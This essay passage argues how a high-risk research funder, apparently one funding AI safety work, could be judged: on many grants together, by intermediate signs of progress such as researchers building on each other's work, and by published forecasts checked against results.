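A hits-based funder should at least ask to be judged on many grants together. If each grant has a 5 percent chance of a major success, a funder will see no successes among 20 grants 36 percent of the time. If the chance is 2 percent, that rises to 67 percent, so 20 failures are weak evidence about which funder is better. With 200 grants, the first funder can expect ten successes and the second four, a difference that is much easier to detect. A billion dollars pays for 200 grants of $5 million but only six the size of Resolution's. Very large grants may be right for other reasons, but a funder that makes them can't rely as heavily on the defence that the failures will average out.

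Such a funder can still state which risk it is targeting and describe a hit clearly enough for someone else to recognise one. It can say who would use the result and why nobody else is paying for the work. It can also check whether a success might do harm, because a strange idea that transforms alignment might also transform capability, and a funder looking for extreme results will also find extreme harms unless it screens for them.

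Exploratory work can also show intermediate signs of progress. For the most theoretical part of Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple expected researchers to change problems every few months if necessary. He planned to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work, and partly by subjective review. Theorists can cite one another without helping anyone else, so it would be better to count use by people outside the programme. Even so, his measure would let a funder check for progress without anyone having to predict a discovery.

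Publishing forecasts with their results would also help a hits-based funder. It might record a 5 percent chance that a grant produces a method a frontier developer uses within four years, and a 40 percent chance that other researchers build on the work within two. If, over 200 grants, about 5 percent of the 5 percent predictions come true, outsiders will have a reason to trust the funder's judgement about the next strange idea. If none come true, the funder will have learned that it overestimated its chances of success. The forecasts would take perhaps an extra hour of work per grant.
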